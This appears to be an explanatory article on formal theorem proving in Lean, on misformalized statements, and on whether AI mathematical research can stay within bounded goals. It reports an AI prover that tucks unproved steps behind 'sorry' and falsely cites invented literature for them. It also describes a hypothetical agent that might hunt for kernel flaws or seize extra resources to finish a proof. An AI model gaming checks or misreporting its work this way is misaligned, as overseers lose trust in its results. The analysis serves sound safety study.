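# Mathematics and formal theorem proving as research with checkable goals

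## What a checkable goal in mathematics is, and why it looks bounded

Formal theorem proving means writing mathematics in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. It began in the late 1960s as slow, specialist work that few mathematicians used. In the 2020s it became one of the main ways artificial intelligence contributes to mathematics, because an AI system can propose a proof and a separate program can check whether it is correct. The best-known result so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found with the company's model Claude and released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge published the proof as computer code, and according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the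 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations behind the checking software and its library certified it a day later.

In this kind of work, unlike most research, whoever sets the task can write down in advance exactly what would count as success. This matters for AI safety because much of the concern about advanced AI starts with systems that pursue goals they can never finish, and so can always use more time, computing power and freedom from interruption. If AI systems can do important research while pursuing only goals they can finish, people might get the benefits of AI research without building such systems, and mathematics looks like the most promising field for this.

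### Conjectures, proofs and formal proofs

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that nobody has proved or disproved. The Collatz conjecture, for example, concerns a procedure that starts with any positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. Since there are infinitely many starting numbers, no number of successful examples can establish it. That takes a proof, an argument that derives the statement from definitions and axioms by logical steps.

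Mathematicians write proofs for one another and leave out many steps. A trained reader fills in the gaps, but sometimes assumes a gap can be filled when it cannot. Researchers also cannot personally check every earlier result that new work depends on. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), they rely on papers by people they know or from journals they trust.

In a formal proof, every definition and step is written in a formal language with a fixed grammar and fixed rules of inference, so a program can check each step without understanding what the proof is about. People write and check such proofs in software called a proof assistant. Translating an ordinary statement or proof into the formal language is called formalization, or autoformalization when an AI system does it.

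### From Automath to Lean

The earliest programs for mathematical logic looked for proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces them to Newell and Simon's Logic Theory Machine of 1956, which used rules of thumb to search for proofs, and to the resolution method that John Alan Robinson introduced in 1965. In 1967 the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas Govert de Bruijn began work on Automath, a language for writing down whole mathematical theories, with a program that checked what people had written instead of looking for proofs itself. In the 1970s L. S. van Benthem Jutting used it to check an entire textbook, Edmund Landau's *Foundations of Analysis*. Automath never found many users, but later systems used its ideas.

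Several families of proof assistant followed: Mizar, the HOL systems, Isabelle, and Coq (now called Rocq). Their best-known successes were theorems whose ordinary proofs had been hard for human referees to check. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four colour theorem in Coq in 2005 (four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must differ), and a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, came later in HOL Light and Isabelle. Both took a great deal of expert work. Most mathematicians stayed away because, as Asterisk's *automating math* explains, formalizing a proof takes far longer than writing it on paper, and the result is far longer too.

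Leonardo de Moura launched Lean, the main example here, at Microsoft Research in 2013. He meant it for proving that computer code is correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). The post was prompted by OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which also came with a Lean formalization. For some years, only de Moura and a student, Sebastian Ullrich, added code to Lean. Many mathematicians began using it after 2017, when volunteers started Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems written in Lean. By May 2025, Mathlib held more than 210,000 theorems and 100,000 definitions.

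Mathlib reduces the work of formalization because a new proof can cite anything already in the library instead of starting from the axioms. Later projects can also use whatever earlier ones add. At a two-week workshop that the Simons Foundation hosted in June 2025, participants finished formalizing the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among large numbers. Mathematicians had known the theorem for over a century, but the workshop added checked lemmas (smaller results used to prove a larger one) that others can build on.

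### One theorem, with and without its proof

A very small theorem shows what working in Lean looks like. It comes from Lean's tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, and its content is that "p and q" holds exactly when "q and p" holds, whatever statements p and q may be. Here it is with the proof missing:

```lean
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q ↔ q ∧ p :=
  sorry
```

Everything before the sign `:=` is the statement, and the proof goes after it. The symbol `∧` means "and", `↔` means "exactly when", and `Prop` marks p and q as statements that may be true or false. The word `sorry` is a placeholder that Lean provisionally accepts in place of any proof. Lean gives the warning "declaration uses `sorry`" for this file, which means that the statement has correct grammar and no undefined terms but has no proof yet.

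Here is the complete version:

```lean
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q ↔ q ∧ p :=
  ⟨fun both => ⟨both.right, both.left⟩, fun both => ⟨both.right, both.left⟩⟩
```

The proof has two halves, one for each direction of "exactly when". Each half takes a proof of the two statements joined by "and", names it `both`, splits it, and puts the parts back in the opposite order. The warning now disappears, and two blue ticks appear in the editor's margin. According to Lean's reference manual, the ticks mean that Lean could interpret the statement and that the kernel has accepted a proof of it, given the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. If the writer had forgotten to swap the parts, Lean would have reported an error, because `both.left` is a proof of p and that position requires a proof of q.

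The kernel is the small core program that decides whether a proof is valid, which it does by checking types. Programming languages sort data into types, such as numbers and text, and reject text where a program needs a number. Lean treats every statement as a type too, and treats the proofs of that statement as objects of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the right type, and this is all that Lean's kernel does. People seldom write out the full object themselves. They use tactics, which are commands that build pieces of a proof automatically. A tactic can contain bugs without doing harm, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces.

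The same design lets people accept a proof from a source that they have no reason to trust, which is what makes it attractive for AI. (For proofs from such sources Lean's developers recommend a further tool, Comparator, which also checks that the theorem someone proved is the theorem that someone else asked for.)

A Lean file that states a theorem and puts `sorry` where the proof would go is, in effect, an exact statement of a research goal. Learn X in Y Minutes, a site of short programming tutorials, states the Collatz conjecture this way in a few lines. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, well over a year before anyone had a proof.

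### Hard to find, quick to check

A program checks a formal proof by going through it once and comparing each step with the rules. A longer proof takes longer to check, but the procedure always ends and involves no guesswork.

Finding a proof is harder than checking one. At each point the searcher could apply any of thousands of known theorems, introduce a new auxiliary object, or prove an intermediate result first, and the number of possible arguments multiplies with every step. Nobody knows beforehand how long the shortest proof is, or whether one exists. As Jiang and colleagues explain, a fair search using Robinson's resolution method will eventually find a proof of any valid formula of first-order logic (the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists"), but it may run forever on a formula that is not valid. While the search is still running, an observer cannot tell from the lack of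 a result whether the formula is valid.

The Riemann hypothesis gives a sense of the gap. It resisted mathematicians for 167 years. Alpöge's own concentrated effort with Claude ran from 6 October to 16 November 2026 and produced about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese news item, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland then ran the proof through checkers that other people had written independently of Lean's kernel. One accepted it in about 28 minutes and another in a little over three. (Those times leave out the work of compiling some 175,000 files first, and of confirming that the theorem was the right one.)

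Checking is easy, though, only once the formal proof exists. For a proof written on paper, the work is in formalizing it, and that work kept mathematicians away from proof assistants for decades. An AI system that writes its proof in Lean from the start, or translates it into Lean, does that work for them.

Curing a disease is a goal that is harder to check and less clearly bounded. Someone first has to define a cure, deciding whether five years without symptoms counts, what share of patients must reach it, and which side effects are acceptable. The evidence then has to come from trials on people, which take years and yield estimates. Even after a treatment passes its trial, another could work in more patients or do less damage. No formal language captures the success condition, because it concerns bodies. Lean's *Interlude*, a chapter on proofs in an introductory programming text, likewise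 limits theorem provers to mathematical claims, noting that they "have nothing to say about the flight capabilities of penguins".

### Bounded and open-ended goals

A bounded goal is one that a person or system can fully achieve, after which nothing more counts as doing better, while an open-ended goal has no point of completion. "Prove this statement in Lean" is bounded, "cure this disease" is at best partly bounded, and "reduce human suffering" is open-ended.

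Lean's logic happens to contain a clean version of the idea that nothing more counts. The kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, a rule that logicians call proof irrelevance. In the words of Lean's tutorial, proofs "carry no information beyond the fact that p is true". A shorter or more elegant proof of a theorem that already has one therefore adds nothing as far as the kernel is concerned. (Mathematicians may well feel otherwise.)

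Whether a piece of mathematical research is bounded depends on how someone has specified the task. "Find important mathematics" uses the same concepts and software as "prove this statement", but it is open-ended, because no theorem would be the last important one. The kernel can't help with that goal. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Simons Foundation that journals judge a paper on whether its mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean addresses only correctness. Lean will certify even an uninteresting fact, such as that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

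### The argument in five premises

The case for mathematics as research without open-ended goals runs as follows.

1. A machine can decide whether a proof is correct.
2. The formal statement captures what people wanted.
3. Work ends when the system finds a proof or uses up its budget.
4. The system needs nothing beyond the search for a proof.
5. People supply the statements.

Therefore AI can do valuable mathematical research without open-ended goals.

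The argument needs all five. Even a perfect kernel compares the proof only with the statement in the file. That statement may be a misformalization, meaning that it differs from the question its writer meant to express, and then a flawless proof settles the wrong question. In November 2026, before anyone had verified Alpöge's files, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* cautioned that Lean cannot confirm that the claim at the top of a file is the famous problem. Reviewers could compare Alpöge's theorem with the statement already in Mathlib, and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that they matched.

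The premise about stopping contains an "or" because a search may never succeed. In that case, the work ends only when it reaches its budget, a limit on time, computing power or money set in advance. The fourth premise is appealing because of the contrast with medicine. A system that searches for proofs writes text, which a checker accepts or rejects. The system needs no laboratory or patients, and it seems to need no influence over anybody.

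The argument depends heavily on the premise that people supply the statements, even though this premise looks the most like a formality. The conclusion is about *valuable* research, and a theorem's value has to come from the choice of statement, since neither kernels nor budgets can provide it. Jiang and colleagues count choosing questions, along with developing definitions and conjectures, as part of mathematical research. On their description, the argument gives AI one part of the research and reserves another for people, so its conclusion covers only the mathematics that can be done under that division of labour.

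### Four things that may be bounded

People who call a mathematical task bounded may be referring to any of four things. The success condition is the test for whether the task is done, and premises 1 and 2 are about this. The effort is the time, computing power and money spent on the attempt, which premise 3 is about. The means are the actions the system may take, which are few according to premise 4. The agenda is the choice of which statements to work on, and under premise 5, people make this choice.

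A sharp success condition makes it easy to assume that the whole task is bounded. Suppose someone gives an AI agent (a system that takes many steps by itself, using tools such as code and search) the Collatz conjecture as a Lean file and tells it to replace `sorry` with a proof, whatever it takes. The success condition is as bounded as it could be, because the kernel either accepts a proof of that statement or does not, and a second proof would earn nothing extra.

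The instruction doesn't limit effort. Nobody knows whether a proof exists, so the agent could work for a week or a century, and at any point before it succeeds, more computing power would improve its chances. The instruction doesn't limit means either. The agent could comply by running more searches on the machine it has, renting ten thousand machines, writing to number theorists for their unpublished notes, or looking for a flaw in the kernel that lets a false proof pass. The agent must end by proving one particular statement, but it can choose what to prove before that. It might decide that proving Collatz requires a general theory of such sequences, and spend most of its time on its own conjectures, which no person asked about.

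Someone else could set the same Lean file with different terms: one computer, no network connection, forty-eight hours, and a list of lemmas that the agent may attempt. That task is bounded in all four respects. The formal statement is identical in both tasks, so the limits on effort, means and agenda must come from outside the file.

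## What the proof checker settles and what the statement leaves open

The first two premises of the argument concern the success condition. Premise 1 is that a machine can decide whether a proof is correct, and premise 2 is that the formal statement captures what people wanted. The blue ticks Lean shows beside every finished theorem indicate only that the proof is correct, though a reader can easily take them as confirming the formal statement too.

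### How Lean accepts a proof

A three-line proof can illustrate the whole process. It proves modus ponens, the rule that if P is true and P implies Q, then Q is true.

```lean
theorem mp : ∀ (P Q : Prop), P → (P → Q) → Q := by
  intro P Q hp hpq
  apply hpq
  exact hp
```

The symbol `∀` means "for all", the arrow means "implies", and the word `by` marks the start of the tactics. Lean runs the tactics one at a time and keeps a list of goals still to be proved. At first the only goal is the whole theorem. The `intro` line names the two statements and assumes the two hypotheses, so that `hp` is a proof of P and `hpq` is a proof that P implies Q. The goal is now Q. Since P implies Q, it is enough to prove P, so `apply hpq` changes the goal to P. Then `exact hp` supplies the proof of P, and no goals remain.

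As the tactics run, they build a proof term, which is the complete proof written as a single expression. In this example, the term is `fun P Q hp hpq => hpq hp`. In Lean, a proof that P implies Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, so the term applies `hpq` to `hp`. The kernel then computes the term's type itself. Since `hp` has type P, and `hpq` takes objects of type P and returns objects of type Q, `hpq hp` has type Q, as the theorem requires.

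A proof whose steps are all correct can still rest on a false axiom, which is a statement declared true without proof. Lean's reference manual warns that axioms that are false or contradict one another undermine the foundations of proofs. Lean therefore tracks the axioms behind each theorem, including any that enter through lemmas. The command `#print axioms mp` lists them for this theorem, which has none. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians group related objects and treat them as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that isn't empty.

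The list also shows whether a proof is unfinished. Lean accepts `sorry` by using an axiom called `sorryAx`, from which any statement follows. If a theorem uses `sorry`, or cites a lemma that does, `sorryAx` appears on its list.

This is useful with AI systems, which can be convincing about the parts they have not proved. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran Google DeepMind's agent AlphaProof Nexus on hundreds of open problems and read its best attempts on a sample of those it failed to solve. The agent often moved the entire difficulty into one lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, and left `sorry` there. Telling it not to do this did not help. On several problems it marked lemmas with `sorry` and claimed that they were established results in the literature, but the researchers found that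 it had made them up. A human referee might well accept such a citation, but the axiom list shows that something is missing.

### Checking a proof from an untrusted source

The ticks and the axiom list are enough when the author of a file works in good faith. If the proof comes from a stranger, or from an AI system trained with rewards for getting proofs accepted, the recipient also has to check that the file means what it appears to mean. Comparator is built for this check. Lean's manual calls it the gold standard and reserves it for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large rewards.

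Comparator needs two files. The person who sets the problem writes a challenge, which contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof, and whoever claims to have solved it supplies a solution. The *Zulip Chat Archive*, a record of discussions among Lean's users, has a minimal example that Henrik Böving posted in January 2026, and its theorem happens to be modus ponens again:

```lean
-- the challenge
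theorem mp : ∀ (P Q : Prop), P → (P → Q) → Q := sorry

-- the solution
theorem mp : ∀ (P Q : Prop), P → (P → Q) → Q :=
  fun _ _ hp hpq => hpq hp
```

A settings file names the theorem and lists the axioms that a solution may use. Comparator compiles the files in a sandbox, which has very limited access to the rest of the computer. It then exports the finished proof and checks it outside the sandbox.

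In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe the requirements of Comparator, which they use to grade AI systems on 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solution's theorem and every definition it depends on must be identical to those in the challenge. The proof may use only the permitted axioms, which in this benchmark are Lean's standard three, so a proof with `sorry` fails. The kernel must also recheck the whole submission without relying on the submitter's own compilation.

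According to Adamczewski and Bloom, users must still trust the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox. That is a small amount of software, though Lean's developers have had to fix at least one serious bug in the kernel. A second kernel by a different author reduces the risk, because an error would have to get past both. Lean's *Comparator* page offers one called nanoda as an optional extra. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents another independent checker, which can verify the whole of Mathlib and runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original kernel. This checker is written in Lean, so people can prove theorems about it in Lean, and the paper includes a proof that parts of the kernel are correct.

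Premise 1 therefore holds as stated. If the kernel rejects a proof, the proof is bad, but the statement may still be true. Adamczewski and Bloom accept a proof of either the conjecture or its negation, so that false conjectures can be settled too. They note, however, that a conjecture might be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case neither proof exists.

People must also trust the challenge file. Extra kernels are no help with that, since every one of them takes the statement as given.

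### What a formal statement can get wrong

Many of the statements that AI systems now work on come from Formal Conjectures, an open library that Google DeepMind maintains. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the library holds 7,559 statements in Lean. Of these, 1,642 are open conjectures and 2,923 are results that mathematicians have already proved, at least on paper. The other 2,994 are supporting material, mostly simple facts that test whether the definitions behave as they should. Each entry gives the statement in ordinary wording and in Lean, with labels for its status and field. If a problem asks for an answer, such as the smallest number with some property, the entry has one blank for the answer and another for the proof. The kernel can confirm that an answer is correct, but people still have to judge whether it is mathematically meaningful.

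One of the library's early mistakes shows how a definition can go wrong while looking right. A contributor wanted to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x + 1, and wrote:

```lean
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

This means "for every whole number i, the coefficient of xⁱ in f is odd". No polynomial satisfies that condition, even though it sounds like what the contributor wanted. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are zero, which is even. In x + 1, for example, the coefficient of x² is 0. Any theorem that began "for all polynomials with odd coefficients" would therefore have been vacuous, meaning true only because no such polynomials existed, and a prover could have proved it at once. The correction restricts i to values up to the degree of f.

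### The meaning of density in Erdős problem 125

The polynomial mistake was plainly a mistake. In Erdős problem 125, the trouble was that the ordinary wording allowed more than one reading.

Let A be the set of numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 when written in base 3. It begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13, 27. Let B be the same for base 4, beginning 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20, 21, 64. Adding each member of A to each member of B gives a new set, A + B. The question, which dates from 1996, is whether A + B has positive density, which roughly means that it contains at least a fixed positive fraction of the whole numbers. Simple counting doesn't settle this. Up to a large number N, A has on the order of N^0.63 members and B on the order of N^0.5, which makes about N^1.13 pairs. That is more than enough to cover the numbers up to N if the sums don't coincide too often.

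"Density" has several exact meanings. A set's natural density is the value that its share of the numbers from 1 to N approaches as N grows, if there is one. The numbers with an odd number of binary digits (1, 4 to 7, 16 to 31, and so on) have no natural density. They make up 21 of the first 31 numbers but only 21 of the first 63, and their share keeps swinging between about two thirds and one third. They do have a lower density of one third, the lowest level to which the share keeps returning, and an upper density of two thirds, the highest such level.

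Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent first found a proof with "density" read as natural density. A negative answer on that reading is fairly weak, because a set can lack positive natural density and still contain plenty of numbers. This happens if its share swings forever between a third and two thirds, rather than shrinking to zero. The wording of the problem then changed to "lower density", and the agent solved that version too. The answer is that the lower density of A + B is zero, so there are arbitrarily large N below which A + B contains only a tiny share of the numbers.

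The proof relies on powers of 3 that are close to powers of 4, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 121, and the largest member of B below 256 is 85, so sums of such members are at most 206. Any other sum is at least 243, so A + B contains no number from 207 to 242. Similar gaps occur whenever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4, and the agent's argument builds on them step by step until almost nothing of A + B is left.

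The word "density" matters even more in one part of Problem 741, which asks, roughly, whether a set A whose sums A + A have positive density can always be split into two parts that each have the same property. This question can be formalized in three ways, depending on the kind of density. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the agent disproved the version for natural density and proved the version for upper density, and the version for lower density is still open.

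### Green's problem 57 and Erdős problem 124

Ben Green, a mathematician at Oxford, keeps a list of 100 open problems. Problem 57 asks whether two classes of functions, both with a kind of quadratic structure, are the same. The functions are defined on an abelian group, which is a set with a form of addition where order doesn't matter. An agent built by Tsoukalas and colleagues solved the problem for functions whose values are real numbers. Green then told the researchers that he had meant complex numbers.

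The agent could not immediately settle the version that Green had intended. Numerical calculations suggested a counterexample on a group with three elements, where addition works as on a three-hour clock. The researchers posed a new question in Lean, whether this example refutes the intended conjecture, and the agent proved that it does. Both of the agent's proofs are correct, but the researchers knew which one answered the question only because they could ask the person who had posed it.

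In 2025 Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of Erdős problem 124. Accounts of the case conflict, and Erdős died in 1996, so he could not be asked about the problem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) count it as a misformalization. They say the Lean statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Firsching and colleagues, whose library supplied the statement, agree that it had a fault, an unintended extra hypothesis, but say that Aristotle's proof never used it.

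An extra hypothesis makes a theorem weaker because the theorem then covers fewer cases. But if the proof doesn't use the hypothesis, it also establishes the theorem without it. So if Firsching and colleagues are right, this hypothesis did not weaken the result, and anyone who says that Aristotle proved less than Erdős asked has to point to some other difference. The case is a safer example of a fault that people missed during review than of a proof that settled the wrong question.

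### How common the faults are

Firsching and colleagues sorted the 291 misformalizations that the library's contributors had found and fixed, according to where each one came from.

| Origin | What went wrong | Fixed cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Lean's syntax | 9 | A misplaced bracket in Erdős problem 1054 |
| Translation | How Lean represents objects | 103 | Polynomials with odd coefficients |
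| Translation | Content of the original left out or misstated | 140 | A missing hypothesis that made a statement disprovable |
| Incomplete source | A convention that experts take for granted | 23 | Green's problem 58, which is only about large numbers |
| Faulty source | Wording that changed as people repeated it | 15 | Erdős problem 918 |
| Faulty source | A mathematical error | 1 | Erdős problem 728 |

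Of the 291 faults, 252 arose in translation, and a careful reader could have caught them by checking the Lean statement against the original. That check may not catch the other 39, because the Lean statement may match its source. For example, in Problem 918, which is about colouring infinite graphs, Erdős and András Hajnal required in 1968 that certain parts of the graph need at most a countable infinity of colours. In 1969 Erdős published the problem without the "at most", and in that form it has a trivial solution.

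As originally stated, Problem 728 can be solved in a few lines. The task is to find, for given positive numbers ε and C, whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, with a and b both larger than εn and a + b larger than n + C log n. (Here k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k.) If ε is less than 1, we can let a equal n and choose b large enough to meet the other conditions. Both products are then n!·b!, so one divides the other. This is too easy to have been posed as a problem, and Erdős evidently had something else in mind. The corrected version also requires a + b to be less than n plus another multiple of log n, which rules out this choice when n is large.

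We can't infer from the number of corrections how many faults are left. Firsching and colleagues checked a fixed set of 100 statements from the library, none of them open conjectures, and found 14 unfaithful, which they treat as a minimum. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and only three were weaker than intended.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited the benchmarks that developers use to measure AI provers. They examined five collections, ranging from school olympiad problems to undergraduate textbook exercises, along with modified copies released by other groups. In total there were 13 versions with 10,318 statements, many of them duplicates. They wrote programs in Lean to look for common sources of error. Lean gives every arithmetic operation a value, so 2 divided by 0 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers.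 A statement that ignores these conventions may not mean what its author intended. Other programs searched for counterexamples and for hypotheses that nothing could satisfy.

The programs produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a machine-checkable certificate showing, for instance, that a statement is false or vacuous. Neither figure is an error rate, because the same fault can appear in several copies, one statement can set off several warnings, and many warnings are false alarms. For example, a warning about division by zero is a false alarm if another part of the statement ensures that the divisor is nonzero. One benchmark, ProverBench, also accounts for 208 of the 398 certified findings, and 199 findings there concern the use of axioms, a different problem from mistranslation. The audit does show that widely used benchmarks contained statements that were trivially true or that no prover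 could legitimately have proved.

These faults can lower or raise a prover's score. The researchers corrected 20 unprovable statements and gave both versions to two AI provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. Correcting statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

One of the audit's own examples is mistaken. The Lean version of a textbook linear algebra exercise about finite-dimensional spaces leaves out "finite-dimensional", and the researchers write that the theorem needs this condition. The theorem holds for vector spaces of any dimension, given the axiom of choice, which Lean includes. The Lean version differs from the exercise only in being more general, so a proof of it would also prove the exercise.

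### Review, tests and attempted proofs

The obvious remedy is to have an expert read the statement. The Formal Conjectures library requires people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics to review every contribution. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, reviewed the 18 conjectures that software had translated into Lean for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. When Erdős had left a problem vague, Bloom chose the version he thought best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest one.

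Experts can disagree, however, about whether a problem has been solved. Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts on their team check each of the nine Erdős statements that their agent proved. Adamczewski and Bloom later pointed out that the nine statements belong to seven problems, of which they consider only four unambiguously resolved. In the other three, the agent had proved a variant, settled only some parts, or answered a question whose wording needed interpretation. Review is also slow, and AI systems can now translate statements into formal language much faster than people can read them.

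Tests catch some faults without an expert. Tsoukalas and colleagues used an AI model to translate 492 open questions into formal statements. The questions came from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work on number sequences and their known properties. Before trying to prove a conjecture about a sequence, the agent had to prove "test lemmas" showing that the formal definition gave the right first few terms. A similar test would have exposed the fault in the polynomial definition immediately, because x + 1 would have failed it.

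A few correct terms don't guarantee the right sequence, though. When each pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the largest possible numbers of regions inside are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, but 31 for six. A definition that used powers of two would pass the first five tests. The tests also apply only to the definition of the sequence, so the conjecture about it could still have a condition missing or two quantifiers in the wrong order. The researchers therefore also reviewed the agent's results by hand, and counted only proofs of conjectures that had passed.

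Provers can also help find faulty statements. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly run DeepMind's AlphaProof on the library to look for proofs and disproofs, and Firsching and colleagues report that the results mostly reveal misformalizations. Real open problems are hard, while a faulty statement is often easy to prove or refute, so a prover working through a large collection will tend to succeed on the faulty ones first. A statement that an AI system has just solved is therefore more likely to be faulty than one picked at random, and deserves a closer look. But attempted proofs won't reveal a fault that leaves the statement about as hard as the intended problem.

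Writing the formal statement before anyone has a proof also helps. The library already contained the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomial maps, when Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in July 2026, so a formal proof could use a statement that other people had already written and reviewed. OpenAI likewise based its Navier–Stokes formalization on the library's statement, which covers two of the problem's four official versions. Using an existing statement prevents people from adjusting it to fit their proof, but any error already in it remains.

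### Comparing two formal statements

If people already have a formal statement that they trust, software can compare a new one with it. The natural test is to prove that each implies the other, but this is far too weak, because any two provable statements pass, however unrelated they are. For example, Lean's library contains proofs that 5 is prime and that the square root of 2 is irrational. To prove that the first implies the second, one can ignore the first and prove the second directly. The converse works the same way. As AI provers improve, they will be able to prove more statements directly, so more unrelated pairs will pass.

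Requiring the two statements to match by computation alone is too strict. That would accept 1 + 1 = 2 as a version of 2 = 2 but reject x + y = z as a version of y + x = z.

Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, propose a test between the two. They count statements as equivalent only if a chain of permitted steps leads from each to the other. There are four kinds of step:

- rearranging the logic, for example by swapping the two sides of an "and";
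- replacing an expression by another that a library theorem says is equal or equivalent;
- changing variables, for example by filling in a particular value;
- weakening the statement, for example by dropping one of its claims or adding a hypothesis.

The last two kinds can lose information, so there must be a chain in each direction. Under these rules, a prover can't prove the second statement while ignoring the first. The software checks this by reading the finished proof term, since the tactics that produced it may mention the first statement without using it.

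The researchers tried the method on 1,303 pairs, each consisting of a trusted statement and a candidate translation. Their search program accepted no non-equivalent pairs and recognised 65.6 per cent of the equivalent ones. An earlier method recognised 61.8 per cent and made ten false acceptances. These figures rely on the researchers' relabelling of 102 pairs from equivalent to non-equivalent. Most of those pairs came up for review because the researchers' own tools had not accepted them. With the original labels, the program still made no false acceptances but recognised only 51.4 per cent of the equivalent pairs.

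In a second experiment, the researchers had GPT 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, write the proofs of equivalence. When the prompt allowed any argument that Lean would accept, the model proved both directions for more than 40 of 104 pairs that were not equivalent. The proofs were valid, so a check for validity alone would have accepted all of those pairs. The researchers' audit of the proof terms accepted none of them. With the best of four prompts, the model and the audit together recognised 81.1 per cent of 407 equivalent pairs.

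The method depends on the trusted statement being correct. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a candidate that copies a mistake from the trusted statement still passes, and the software never checks the candidate against the original wording. A rejection doesn't prove that two statements differ, because the search may simply have failed to find a chain.

### Why no formal check reaches the intention

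A formal check can compare only statements written in a formal language. To check a Lean statement of problem 57 against what Green had in mind, somebody would first have to write that down in Lean, and this second statement could also fail to say what he meant. Proving the two statements equivalent would show that their writers agreed. Their agreement is good evidence that they understood Green if they worked independently and poor evidence if one copied from the other, but in either case Green could still reply that he meant something else.

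AI systems already compare Lean statements directly with the ordinary wording. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested language models on 92 problems for which they already knew what was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found 91 per cent of the errors, but only about a quarter of the errors it flagged were real. Such results are useful for deciding what a person should read first, and better models will presumably do better. Like an expert, however, such a model gives a judgement without a proof that a kernel could check. It also compares the statement with the problem as worded, and the trouble with problem 728 was that the statement translated that wording perfectly.

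Sometimes the person who posed a question had no definite intention for the formal statement to match. Someone who asks whether a set "has positive density" may never have considered that the set's share of the first n integers might never approach a limit as n grows, and so may never have chosen between natural and lower density. A Lean statement must specify which density is meant, and whoever chooses it is partly interpreting the old question and partly deciding what the question will be from then on.

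Premise 2 therefore holds better for some problems than for others. It is strongest for a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, which has a short statement in Mathlib built from definitions that many people use. It is much weaker when an AI model has only recently translated a conjecture and nobody has read the translation.

The success condition is still precise when premise 2 fails. On problem 125, the agent met its success condition and stopped. The work continued because people looked at the proof, decided that the problem was not about natural density, and gave the agent a different statement to prove.

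## How AI systems search for proofs: competition problems

Once people have agreed on a formal statement, an AI system still has to find a proof. Developers have worked out how to do this largely on competition problems, which are hard for people but have short, known solutions. Premises 3 and 4, about when the work ends and what the system needs, also seem most likely to hold for these problems.

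### Tactics as moves in a game

The Putnam Competition is a yearly contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. One of its easiest problems ever, from 1988, asks for a proof that every composite number equals xy + xz + yz + 1 for some positive whole numbers x, y and z. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *PutnamBench*, give a Lean proof by OpenAI's model GPT-4o. In condensed form, the same argument runs:

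```lean
theorem composite_form (a b : ℤ) (ha : 2 ≤ a) (hb : 2 ≤ b) :
    ∃ x y z : ℤ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
      x * y + x * z + y * z + 1 = a * b := by
  use a - 1, b - 1, 1
  exact ⟨by linarith, by linarith, by linarith, by ring⟩
```

A composite number is a product ab where a and b are both at least 2. The hypotheses `ha` and `hb` are these two assumptions. The symbol `∃` means "there exist". The `use` line gives values for x, y and z, which leaves three inequalities and an equation to prove. In the last line, the tactic `linarith` proves the inequalities, and `ring` proves the equation by multiplying out.

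Searching for this proof is much like playing chess. The goals still to be proved are the position, and each tactic is a move. At the start, `use 1, 1, 1` would also be a legal move, but it leads to the goal ab = 4, which is false for most a and b. No later move can make it provable, so the searcher has to go back and try other values. Nothing in the statement suggests a − 1, but once someone has thought of it, standard tactics finish the proof.

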